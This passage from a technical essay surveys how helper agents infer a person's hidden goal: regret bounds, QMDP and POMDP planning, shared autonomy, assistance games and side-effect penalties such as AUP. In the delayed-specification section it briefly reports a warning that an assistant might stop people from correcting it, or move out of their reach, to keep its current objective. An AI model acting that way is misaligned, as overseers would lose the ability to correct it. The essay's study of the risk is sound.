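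The proof adapts an older one about learning. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, considered a program that must answer yes-or-no questions according to an unknown rule. If it always answers with the majority of the rules that fit what it has seen, each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. Offering help is a similar prediction about what the agent will do next.

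The most probable goal may not point to the help most likely to be accepted. Suppose goal A has a probability of 0.4 and goals B and C have 0.3 each. A lies behind the left-hand door, and B and C lie behind the right. A is the best guess about the goal, but the agent would accept help with the right-hand door with probability 0.6. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, drew the same distinction for learning programs and warned that following the single most probable hypothesis can give quite poor predictions. The entropy bound applies to an observer that chooses the help most likely to be accepted.

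### A wrong prior and the limits of any policy

The observer may also have the wrong prior. If it uses probabilities Q when the true ones are P, the same proof limits the refusals for goal g to log₂(1/Q(g)), and the average becomes

expected refusals ≤ entropy of P + Σ P(g) × log₂(P(g)/Q(g))

The extra term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two priors agree. If the observer treats the eight goals in the table as equally likely, the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. If the goals really are equally likely but the observer uses the table's probabilities, the bound is 3 + 1.25 = 4.25. An observer that doesn't trust its prior can therefore treat all the goals as equally likely, which guarantees at most log₂|G| refusals whichever goal is true. If an observer gives the true goal a probability of zero, the extra term is infinite and there is no guarantee.

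No policy can do much better in every case. For example, if a path forks three times and leads to eight equally likely goals, the agent is as likely to go left as right at each fork. Any observer therefore guesses wrong half the time and averages 1.5 refusals. Fern and colleagues proved that for some problems every policy has an expected regret of at least log₂|G|/2, which is half the upper bound for equally likely goals.

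The layout of the routes matters as much as the number of goals. If eight rooms open one after another off a single corridor, the observer can keep offering help with the next stretch of corridor. The agent refuses at most once, when it turns into its room, and by then the observer knows which room it wants.

### What planning further ahead would add

Finding the best policy can be extremely hard. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an observer can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The narrower helper-action model is just as hard when chance affects the outcome.

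In the problems used in the proof, the agent's goal is to make one hidden clause of a logical formula true. The agent and the observer take turns setting the variables, and the agent chooses at random, so its choices reveal nothing about the clause. To be sure of success, the observer needs a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the agent does. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because the agent's actions give almost no information until it is too late to help. An observer in a long shared corridor has the same difficulty.

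In an easier case, where the agent has exactly one acceptable action for each situation and goal, looking ahead can't improve on the simple policy. The agent will do the same thing next whatever the observer offers, so the observer learns as much by helping as by watching. Because a wrong offer also doesn't use up any later chance to help, waiting has no option value.

Experiments with people also favoured simple planning. In one game, 12 graduate students walked through a grid in which every square had four doors, and an assistant tried to open the door they needed next. Two versions that did not plan several moves ahead reduced the number of actions by 55% and 51%. An assistant that opened doors at random would have reduced it by 25%, and one that knew the goal by 78%. With simulated players, looking three moves ahead increased the reduction from 54% to 62%, but each decision took about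 80 times as long. Opening the wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant always opened a door.

### When a mistake is permanent

Acting immediately is safe on the assumption that wrong help does no lasting harm. The proof covers only the number of mistakes. If each mistake causes a loss of at most c and the observer can carry on afterwards, its expected loss is at most c times the entropy. The key that the observer can take back is an example. Two equally likely rooms have an entropy of 1 bit and a mistake causes a loss of 2, so the bound is 2. The observer guesses wrong half the time, so its actual expected loss is 1.

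With the original key, the observer can also make only one mistake, but it carries a penalty of 30. The observer can't use what it learns from the mistake, because it has no key left. The person can't decline the help either, since the key breaks whether or not they wanted that door open. Littlestone pointed out that a limit on the number of mistakes doesn't show how early they will come. An observer with one key could make its mistake on the first attempt, which would be as bad as being wrong every time.

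In a second experiment by Fern and colleagues, participants cooked one of eight recipes in a simulated kitchen. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but the researchers did not let it pour them into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. The experiment therefore did not test when an assistant should pour. One version of the assistant stepped in more readily and saved 64% of the participants' actions. The other tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, and saved 54%. The two versions also estimated the value of helping differently, so readiness to act may not explain the whole gap.

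Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most regret guarantees exclude permanent damage in a similar way. In standard online learning, where a program improves as it goes along, actions have no lasting effect on the environment. Models that allow lasting effects usually assume either that the program can reverse them or that it regularly returns to its starting point.

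A recent result on assistance games, in which a helper shares a person's objective without knowing it, also depends on each round starting afresh. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a helper that responds to a person's action in each round, while the person's preference may change between rounds. The paper's learning methods achieve, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best pair of strategies. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a bad response doesn't affect what is possible in the next round, so the helper can safely learn from its mistakes.

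Without such assumptions, no guarantee is possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. The observer with the key is better placed because it can decline to act, and the person's steps give it evidence that this learner never gets.

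Some regret guarantees appear to cover irreversible errors only because they compare the learner with the best it could still do from its current position. A learner that has already reached "Hell" therefore counts as successful. By this measure, an observer that has broken its key in the wrong door has no further regret, because nothing it does now can make a difference, even though it has lost 30 compared with an observer that knew the goal from the start.

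### Following the top-ranked goal one step at a time

Acting on the best guess can also be safe when the evidence is noisy and never rules a goal out. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proved this for robots that a person controls through brain signals. At each step, a decoder guesses the person's goal, and the robot combines all the guesses so far. It then moves as if the most probable goal were certain. Kim and colleagues call such planners "goal-committing", but the commitment lasts only one step, and the robot can turn round as soon as another goal becomes more likely.

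Their bound requires the following assumptions:

- The person has one fixed goal, and all K goals are equally likely at first.
- Given the goal, the decoder's outputs are independent of each other and of what the robot does.
- The planner knows how often the decoder confuses each goal with each other goal.
- Costs are bounded, and each step spent pursuing a wrong goal adds an expected cost between two fixed positive amounts, of which the larger is Δ.

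The regret then depends on how well the decoder separates the two goals that are hardest to tell apart. Kim and colleagues measure this with a quantity called Chernoff information, Γ, which is zero if the decoder's outputs are distributed in the same way for both goals. The probability that the top-ranked goal is wrong after t outputs is at most (K − 1) × exp(−tΓ). Adding this up over all steps gives

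expected regret ≤ Δ × (K − 1) / (exp(Γ) − 1)

This limit doesn't grow with the length of the task. But if the decoder cannot distinguish some pair of goals at all, the regret grows in proportion to the task's length, however accurate the decoder is about the other goals. Planners that hedge between goals need an additional assumption.

In a simulation with four goals, Kim and colleagues compared five decoders that were all right 50% of the time. Regret over 600 steps rose from 22.7 to 162.6 as one pair of goals became harder to separate. They also found two decoders of real brain signals that were both 35.1% accurate in validation but had regrets of 11.3 and 108.8 on new data. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the validation set had only 57 trials and the decoder with less regret was also more accurate on the new data, at 48.3% against 34.7%.

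The person's steps in the key example can be treated as the decoder's outputs. Each step points to the right room with probability 0.75, which gives exp(Γ) = 1.155, so the bound on the number of steps at which the wrong goal is ranked as more likely is 1/0.155, or about 6.5. The true average is 1.5 if the observer breaks ties at random. If a robot walks beside the person towards whichever room is currently more likely, and loses 2 for each step in the wrong direction, it will lose 3 on average, however long the walk.

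The proof relies on the robot being able to turn back and correct its errors. A third of the expected errors come in the first two steps, when the robot has the least evidence. An observer that has used its single-use key cannot correct an error.

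## How should an observer plan across several possible goals?

Following the most probable goal works for a robot that can turn around, but the observer with the single-use key also has to consider what its action would do if the less likely goal were correct. Planners use four main rules to choose an action from a posterior over goals, and these rules give very different results in the key example.

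### Four rules for the same posterior

Let b(g) be the posterior probability of goal g. Let Q_g(a) be the observer's expected total reward if the goal is g and the observer takes action a now, then knows the goal from the next step onwards. If the person with the locked room is going to A, opening A is worth 10, opening B is worth −20, and watching for one step is worth −1 + 10 = 9.

The simplest rule is to pick the most probable goal and follow the best plan for it:

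choose the a that maximises Q_g*(a), where g* is the goal with the highest b(g)

An observer can instead draw a goal at random, in proportion to the posterior, and follow the best plan for that goal. Its chance of taking action a is then

P(a) = Σ b(g) × P(the best plan for g begins with a)

QMDP, which goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, averages the values of each action over the goals before choosing:

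choose the a that maximises Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

QMDP is a shortcut that calculates each Q_g as if the observer will know the goal from the next step onward.

Solving the full POMDP means working out what the observer will really know later. If R(a, g) is the immediate reward, o is what the observer might see next and b_o is its posterior after seeing it, the value of a posterior is

V(b) = max over a of [Σ b(g) × R(a, g) + Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b_o)]

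For the key, this calculation led to waiting for a lead of two. It is usually infeasible for larger problems, since even deciding whether a helper can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete.

| Rule | What the observer with the key does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable goal | Opens a door at once | −5 |
| Sampling | Opens a door at once | −5 |
| QMDP | Waits for a lead of four | 1.83 |
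| Full POMDP | Waits for a lead of two | 3.8 |

A plan for a known goal never includes watching, so an observer that follows one opens a door before the person has moved. A confidence threshold fixes this for an observer that plans for the most probable goal. If it opens the likelier door once that door's probability reaches 0.9, it follows the best policy. The threshold helps less when the observer samples a goal from its probabilities, because at 0.9 it still picks the less likely door one time in ten. It is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its average score is 1.4.

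### Help that suits several goals

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and software adds movements of its own. Many such systems predict the person's goal and help only when their confidence in that prediction passes a threshold. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead applies QMDP, also called hindsight optimisation, to this problem. The robot adds up how much each movement would help with each goal, weighted by the goal's probability, and makes the movement with the highest total.

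The result depends on where the arm is. If it is directly between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, so the robot doesn't help until the person's input favours one of them. If both objects lie ahead, moving forward helps with either, so the robot can start helping at once.

A robot that waits for confidence misses this early help. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested both approaches on a feeding task in which people positioned a fork above one of three bites of food. The system that waited for a confidence threshold took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach it and helped for only 31% of the time. Hindsight optimisation turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites from the start, which users described as the most helpful part. Of the 23 people recruited, 22 completed the task. They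 picked up the intended bite significantly more often with hindsight optimisation than with the threshold system or the joystick alone, and they preferred it to the threshold system.

People did not always like the extra help. In an easier task, ten participants with robotics experience each grasped three objects with both systems. They were faster and used the joystick less with hindsight optimisation, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer the threshold system, though that preference was not statistically significant.

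*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar average for a simulated household helper. The helper keeps a list of possible goals and multiplies the time it could save on a subgoal by the share of the listed goals that require that subgoal. If it can't tell which table the plates are for, it hands them to the person.

Planning and inference can interfere with each other. If a robot pulls the arm towards the cup and then treats that movement as evidence, it becomes more confident that the person wants the cup, and pulls harder. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by updating the posterior only on the person's joystick input.

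### Keeping both goals reachable

In shared control, the robot can correct most movements a moment later. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) tested QMDP on puzzles where some choices are permanent. The paper's program, CLIPS, helps a simulated person reach one of four coloured gems on a grid. Locked doors block the way to many of the gems, and each key opens one door of its colour and then disappears.

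In each of the 30 puzzles, the person gave one instruction, usually after taking some steps. For example, they might ask for a red key when several were available. CLIPS inferred a posterior from the steps and the instruction, using a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given plan would be to say those words. In the main test, it then kept that posterior fixed and used QMDP to choose how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with sampling a goal from the same posterior, and repeated the comparison on 25 household tasks such as setting a table.

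| Tasks | Rule | Share of chosen help that was right | Share of the right help chosen | Relative plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, keys and gems | QMDP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Doors, keys and gems | Sampling | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Household | QMDP | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household | Sampling | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.22 |

On the grid puzzles, the difference in accuracy is only about twice the standard error of each figure, so the household tasks are stronger evidence for averaging. But one grid puzzle best shows why averaging matters for irreversible actions. The person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 gives the quickest route to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but using the key there makes the green gem unreachable. Door 3 leads to both gems. QMDP chose door 3, while sampling chose door 2 in 66% of runs. A planner that followed the most probable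 goal would choose door 2 every time, because it would consider only the blue gem.

The single-use key example has the same structure if we add a third door, to a longer route that reaches both rooms. Suppose that opening this door is worth 6 whichever room the person wants. If the observer has to act while both rooms are equally likely to be the goal, opening door A or door B is worth −5 on average, so an observer that averages over the goals will open the third door. An observer that plans for one goal at a time will never open it, because it is not the best choice for either goal alone.

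Averaging over goals does not protect against a wrong posterior. In one grid puzzle, the person took a poor route to their true goal, and CLIPS inferred the wrong one. QMDP then committed to the wrong help, whereas sampling sometimes picked the right goal by chance.

A similar effect appeared when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues removed the instructions, so that the program had only the person's movements to go on. On the grid puzzles, the average probability of the true goal fell from 0.74 to 0.31, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. Sampling then chose the right help 72% of the time, against 43% for QMDP, though both identified only about 40% of the help that was needed. Sampling had no such advantage on the household tasks. Continuing to update the posterior while helping made a much bigger difference. On the grid puzzles, 88% of the help QMDP chose was then right, and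 it identified 90% of the help that was needed. An observer that doubts its posterior therefore has more to gain from watching longer than from choosing at random, provided that it can still keep watching.

### Why QMDP waits too long

In the key example, QMDP errs toward waiting, unlike the planners that open a door at once. It assigns watching a value of 9 regardless of the posterior, because it assumes that one more step will reveal the goal and that the observer will then open the right door.

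| Current lead | Value of acting now | True value of watching | QMDP's value of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.69 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.93 | 7.93 | 9 |
| 4 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 9 |

Opening the likelier door is worth 30p − 20, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.967. A lead of three gives only 0.964, so the observer waits for a lead of four. The extra watching lowers its score from 3.8 to 1.83. The observer would also ignore the passage worth 6, although opening it immediately would then be the best policy.

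An observer using QMDP can wait forever if new evidence stops arriving. In a long shared corridor, QMDP still gives watching a value of 9 because it assumes the next step will reveal the goal. The observer loses a point each time it watches, and the assumption never changes because QMDP doesn't account for how informative the steps are.

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that QMDP can overestimate the value of a situation but never underestimates it. QMDP values opening a door correctly because no later choice remains, but it overvalues watching because it assumes the observer will have perfect information before choosing. It therefore favours actions that keep options open, and its error is largest when the next observation will reveal little.

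If QMDP recommends an action that leaves no later choice, the observer can safely take it, because QMDP calculates that action's value exactly and still ranks it above every alternative, even though it overestimates the alternatives. When QMDP recommends waiting, it may do so only because it overestimates the value of waiting. Both conclusions assume that the observer's probabilities are right.

QMDP has the same fault in other problems. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a small example in which an agent must guess a hidden state, and can first take an action that QMDP wrongly treats as revealing it. The best achievable value is 0.5, but QMDP gives the useless action a value close to 1. The fast informed bound, a more careful shortcut, assumes that the agent learns the state one step late, and makes the same mistake. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially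 Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that each step of this method gives an estimate at least as close to the true value as QMDP's. But when the goal never changes, learning it one step late is as good as learning it now, so the fast informed bound also gives watching the key-holder's next clue a value of 9.

An observer can reduce the error by working out what the next few steps would show and using QMDP only after that. If it looks one step ahead in this way, it opens the door at a lead of three and earns 3.36. It has to look six steps ahead to find the best rule, which is to open the door at a lead of two.

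QMDP also never gives up reward to gain information. Suppose the observer could ask the person which room they want, losing 2 points but always getting a true answer. Asking would be worth 8, more than twice as much as the best policy without asking. But QMDP values asking at 8 and watching at 9, so the observer never asks. Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because a person with a joystick constantly supplies information, and a robot that steered people into revealing positions would probably annoy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a weakness of CLIPS, and propose planning over future beliefs so that an assistant can ask questions.

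A planner could assume the opposite, that it will learn nothing more. Javdani and colleagues describe an earlier shared-control system that planned this way and replanned as new input arrived. At even odds, an observer making this assumption would leave the key unused and score 0. The true value of 3.8 lies between this and QMDP's 9, and where it falls depends on how quickly the person's steps reveal the goal.

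### Assistance games

So far the person has acted as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that somebody is trying to help can choose actions that reveal more about their goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and each sees what the other does. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ describing what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both know the initial probability of each value.

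Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model is a special case in which θ is a goal, but it treats the person's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. An assistance game treats the person as a second decision-maker, who gains whenever the robot understands them better. The person therefore has an incentive to behave informatively, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives this incentive as the reason for the word "cooperative" in the assistance game's original name.

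Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a single POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of situation and value of θ. The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history, because at least one best pair of strategies uses only the current situation and the robot's posterior. Games in which two players each hold private information are generally much harder to solve.

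Their example shows why a person might give up some reward to be understood. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly more valuable. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. But the robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on its own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only at 0.5.

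The same team then simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned from a demonstration and then acted alone. Demonstrations chosen to teach the robot led to less regret than demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible.

For the key, the person could give a clear signal by always taking their first step towards the right room. The observer would then know the goal after one step and score 9 instead of 3.8, and QMDP's value for watching would be correct. The signal would be worth giving if it lost the pair less than 5.2 points. CLIPS provides some evidence that such signals work, since adding a spoken instruction to the person's movements raised the probability of the true goal from 0.31 to 0.74.

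### When one informative action is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of assistance games in which QMDP's one-step assumption is exact. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and a human and then a robot each place one more to build one of two shapes. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block loses 1.

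Start with a robot that interprets actions literally, as the choices of somebody working alone. A block at the side is the only correct move for the two-sided shape, but one of two correct moves for the other. If b is the robot's initial probability for the two-sided shape, then after seeing a perfectly rational human place a block at the side it becomes

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

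The robot's probability cannot rise above this ceiling, however rational it assumes the human to be. If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to one third, so the robot places its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again builds the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants the two-sided shape cannot get it built with any move.

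Both players can solve this by reasoning about each other for one round. The human works out how the literal robot would respond to each move, assuming the robot sometimes chooses at random. Placing a block at the side makes the robot slightly more likely to build the two-sided shape, and placing one on top makes it slightly more likely to build the other, so each move is the human's best choice for only one shape. A robot that expects this reasoning can identify the shape from a single move, whatever its initial probabilities.

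Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that the one-step assumption is exact under two conditions:

- Every goal has at least one best signalling action, and no action is a best signal for two goals.
- Signalling loses nothing, so the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

They call such games action-separable and give a procedure that checks whether a situation meets the conditions and finds the signals. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The paperclip example fails the second condition, because the human has to give up a little reward to be understood.

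The result holds in the limit of perfectly rational players. When b is below one third, the human's advantage from signalling shrinks exponentially as the literal robot in the calculation becomes less random, so the human must be extremely precise for the signal to stay clear. The robot also depends on the human signalling deliberately. A person who wanted the mixed shape but gave the robot no thought might put the first block at the side, and the robot would then be certain that they wanted the two-sided shape and complete it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least gives people a way to control the outcome, which the literal robot sometimes doesn't.

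### Learning what the signals mean

Some useful signals have no natural meaning. In a shared corridor, the person could walk along the left-hand wall to signal room A and the right-hand wall to signal room B, without losing any time. But if both walls are equally good routes to either room, reasoning about a literal observer gives the person no reason to choose one wall over the other, so the procedure for finding signals would fail. The pair would need to agree on a code or learn one from experience.

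The learning methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address this problem. In each round the assistant responds to the person's action, and both then see the reward. The number of possible codes grows very fast: with ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. To measure success, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward the pair actually earned)

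with α set at 1 − 1/e, the limit for efficient methods. Over T rounds, their methods keep this regret to roughly T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore falls as T^(−1/4), and the guarantee takes 16 times as many rounds to halve. If the two sides start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant, regret falls to roughly √T, and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

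The proof also suggests that the person should change their signals rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly when they do. Part of the regret comes from the assistant having to catch up after each change.

These guarantees assume that the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which few people would do, and that the person's preferences do not change in response to what the assistant has done. The methods also need many rounds, and the observer with the single-use key has only one. The pair would therefore have to learn their signals beforehand, on tasks where a misunderstanding does no lasting harm.

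## What can an observer usefully do before the goal is known?

The observer with the single-use key only watches while it waits, and it loses a point for each step. Most observers can do something useful in that time. An observer can start on work that the person will need whichever room they want, or move to where it could help with either. It may even be able to help without inferring the goal, by giving the person more choices and letting them decide.

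### Work that every likely goal needs

Suppose the key is rusty, and the observer has to clean it for two steps before it will turn in either lock. An observer that waits for a lead of two always watches for at least two steps, so it can clean the key while it watches and still score 3.8. If it chose a door first and then cleaned the key, the person would wait two steps longer and the score would fall to 1.8.

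Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give two everyday examples. Cooks in an empty restaurant don't know what the next customer will order, but they can prepare for the dishes customers are likely to want. An Uber driver between jobs can drive to a place close to many likely customers.

Useful work also changes how long the observer should wait. If the work is worth half a point per step, each step of watching loses only 0.5 points instead of 1. The best policy is then to wait for a lead of three, which scores 6.14, compared with 5.4 for a lead of two.

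The observer still has to find out which work the possible goals share. In programming, an assistant can estimate this from how predictable the next piece of code is. Coding assistants often write too much, so a programmer accepts a long block of code and then has to fix what the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They took programs that people had written and picked a random point in each. A language model then estimated the probability of the text that followed by multiplying the probabilities of successive short pieces. The researchers kept the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write only that much. With a threshold of 0.5, pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give running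 totals of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.24, so the assistant would learn to write the first two.

Predictable text is often text that many different programs need. Its probability is an average over everything the programmer might be trying to write. If a stretch of text has a probability of 0.9, the goals that would never lead to it have a total probability of at most 0.1.

In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, a language model took the programmer's role on difficult coding problems. The model's success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

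A programmer can delete a bad suggestion, so these results don't show how well the method would work for irreversible actions. With a threshold of 0.5, almost half of programmers might have wanted something else. An observer that can't undo its actions would have to set the threshold based on the stakes, as the observer with the key does.

### Waiting for somebody to reveal the goal

The person's steps give the observer with the key a little evidence at a time. Turner and colleagues studied an observer that instead learns the whole goal at once. In their delayed specification game, a kind of assistance game, only the human knows the reward function R at first. R gives the value of each state. At each step, the human reveals R to the assistant with probability p. Until then, the assistant knows only how probable each reward function is.

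Once the assistant knows the goal, it simply follows the best plan for it. Before that, according to a theorem by Turner and colleagues, it should act as if its reward in each state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*_R(s)]

and discount each future step by (1 − p)γ. E is the average over the possible goals. γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. V*_R(s) is the largest discounted total the assistant could earn from s if it knew that the goal was R.

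The first term is the state's average value while the goal remains unknown. The second is how well placed the assistant would be if it learned the goal in that state. The extra factor of 1 − p in the discount is the chance that the assistant will still be waiting after the next step. The theorem turns a POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process, which computers can solve efficiently.

An example with two rooms shows how the formula works. The assistant stands at a junction, and each room is equally likely to be the goal. The right room gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while the wrong room and the junction give nothing. The assistant can't leave a room once it has entered.

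In either room, the average reward is ½ and the average value of knowing the goal is ½ × 1/(1 − γ), because half the time the assistant is in the wrong place for good. At the junction the reward is 0, but an assistant that learns the goal there can enter the right room one step later, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). Staying is therefore better if

p × γ/(1 − γ) > (1 − p) × ½ + p × ½ × 1/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to p > (1 − γ)/γ. With γ at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.11.

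| Chance per step of learning the goal (p) | R′ in a room | R′ at the junction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.45 | Enter a room now |
| 0.11 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | Stay at the junction |

If the assistant enters at once, it has a half chance of a reward that starts immediately, whereas if it stays, it is certain to get the reward, but later. It learns the goal after 1/p steps on average, and it should stay if it expects this to take no more than about nine steps. If γ is below 0.5, the threshold for p is above 1, so the assistant should never wait.

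The same reasoning applies to the key. Suppose the observer can't see the person's steps, but at each step the person tells it the right room with probability p. Waiting for the message is worth 10 − 1/p. That beats leaving the key unused if p is above 0.1, and beats the 3.8 from watching the person's steps if p is above about 0.16.

Two shortcuts from the previous section are extreme cases of this rule. As p approaches 1, the rule becomes QMDP, which assumes that the observer will know the goal after the next step. As p approaches 0, it becomes the planner that assumes no further learning. An observer that can estimate p can therefore avoid the overlong waits that QMDP tends to produce.

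The model assumes that the assistant's actions don't affect when it learns the goal. Turner and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when the assistant shares an environment with people. The assistant may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, or it may go so far away that they can no longer reach it easily. In both cases, keeping its own options open makes the assistant less likely to learn the goal.

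### A penalty for losing abilities

In the delayed game, the assistant needs probabilities for all the possible goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents a method for designers who can't supply them. Suppose a factory robot has the wrong reward function. If it goes to the wrong place, the designers can correct it and nothing is lost. If it breaks expensive equipment, correcting it afterwards doesn't help. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, discourages the second kind of mistake by penalising the robot for changing what it is able to achieve:

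R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

R is the reward the designers specified. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the robot could get under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over n such goals. λ scales the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, because actions such as breaking equipment or spilling paint interfere with a wide range of goals. The formula uses the absolute value of each change, so it also penalizes the robot for gaining abilities.

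Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to reach a target and could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way. In the second, the agent could bump into a person walking back and forth. They compared an agent that received only the reward for reaching the target with one that also received the AUP penalty, based on 20 random auxiliary goals.

The researchers then scored both agents on goals neither had seen. Each agent's score was the reward it earned under the new goal in its first ten steps, plus the most it could still earn if it then learned that goal.

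| Advantage of the AUP agent | Crate | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals on which it scored higher, out of 1,000 | 780 | 493 |
| Average advantage on random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage on random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage when the true goal penalised the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage when the true goal was the exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

Turner and colleagues expected the large advantages in the fourth row, since AUP was meant to pass these tests. The random goals are a better test of whether the agent had kept its options open. AUP helped with these in the crate world but made little difference in the other, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why. Turner also reports in his thesis that AUP works in much larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, without making the agent worse at its intended task.

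The designers still have to choose λ and what to compare each action with, which Turner and colleagues call "more of an art than a science". The delayed game offers some guidance, because its solution can be written as the average reward minus a penalty for lost ability, weighted by p/(1 − p). The weight is 0.11 if p is 0.1, and 1 if p is 0.5, so abilities matter more when the true goal is likely to arrive soon. However, Turner and colleagues have not proved that AUP solves the game.

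The key example shows that penalties like this can stay the same however confident the observer is about the goal. If the auxiliary goals are the two rooms, doing nothing for one step is worth 9 under either goal, because the observer could still open the right door at the next step. Opening door A is worth 10 under one goal and −20 under the other, so the two values change by 1 and 29, an average of 15. The penalty for opening a door is therefore 15λ, whether the observer's posterior is 0.5 or 0.99.

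Every plan that ends with an open door incurs the same penalty, so the best lead to wait for is still two. Once λ is above about 0.25, the penalty is larger than the 3.8 the observer could hope to earn, so the observer never uses the key. The penalty doesn't make the observer ask for more evidence at any setting. AUP is better suited to preventing unforeseen side effects than to deciding when to take an irreversible action that is itself the help.

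### Whose options does the observer preserve?

AUP and the delayed game both measure what the observer could still do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that AUP and similar measures of lost options are defined from the machine's perspective and don't measure what people can do. An observer with the key in its pocket can open either door, so it has kept all its options, but the person may be standing in front of a locked door with none.

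If the person can use the key, the observer can hand it over. Suppose this takes one step. The person then opens the right door and the score is 9, more than twice what the observer can earn by watching and choosing. The observer doesn't need to know the goal to do this, but it gives up the power to decide which door opens. A penalty on changes in the observer's own abilities would therefore discourage the best action available.

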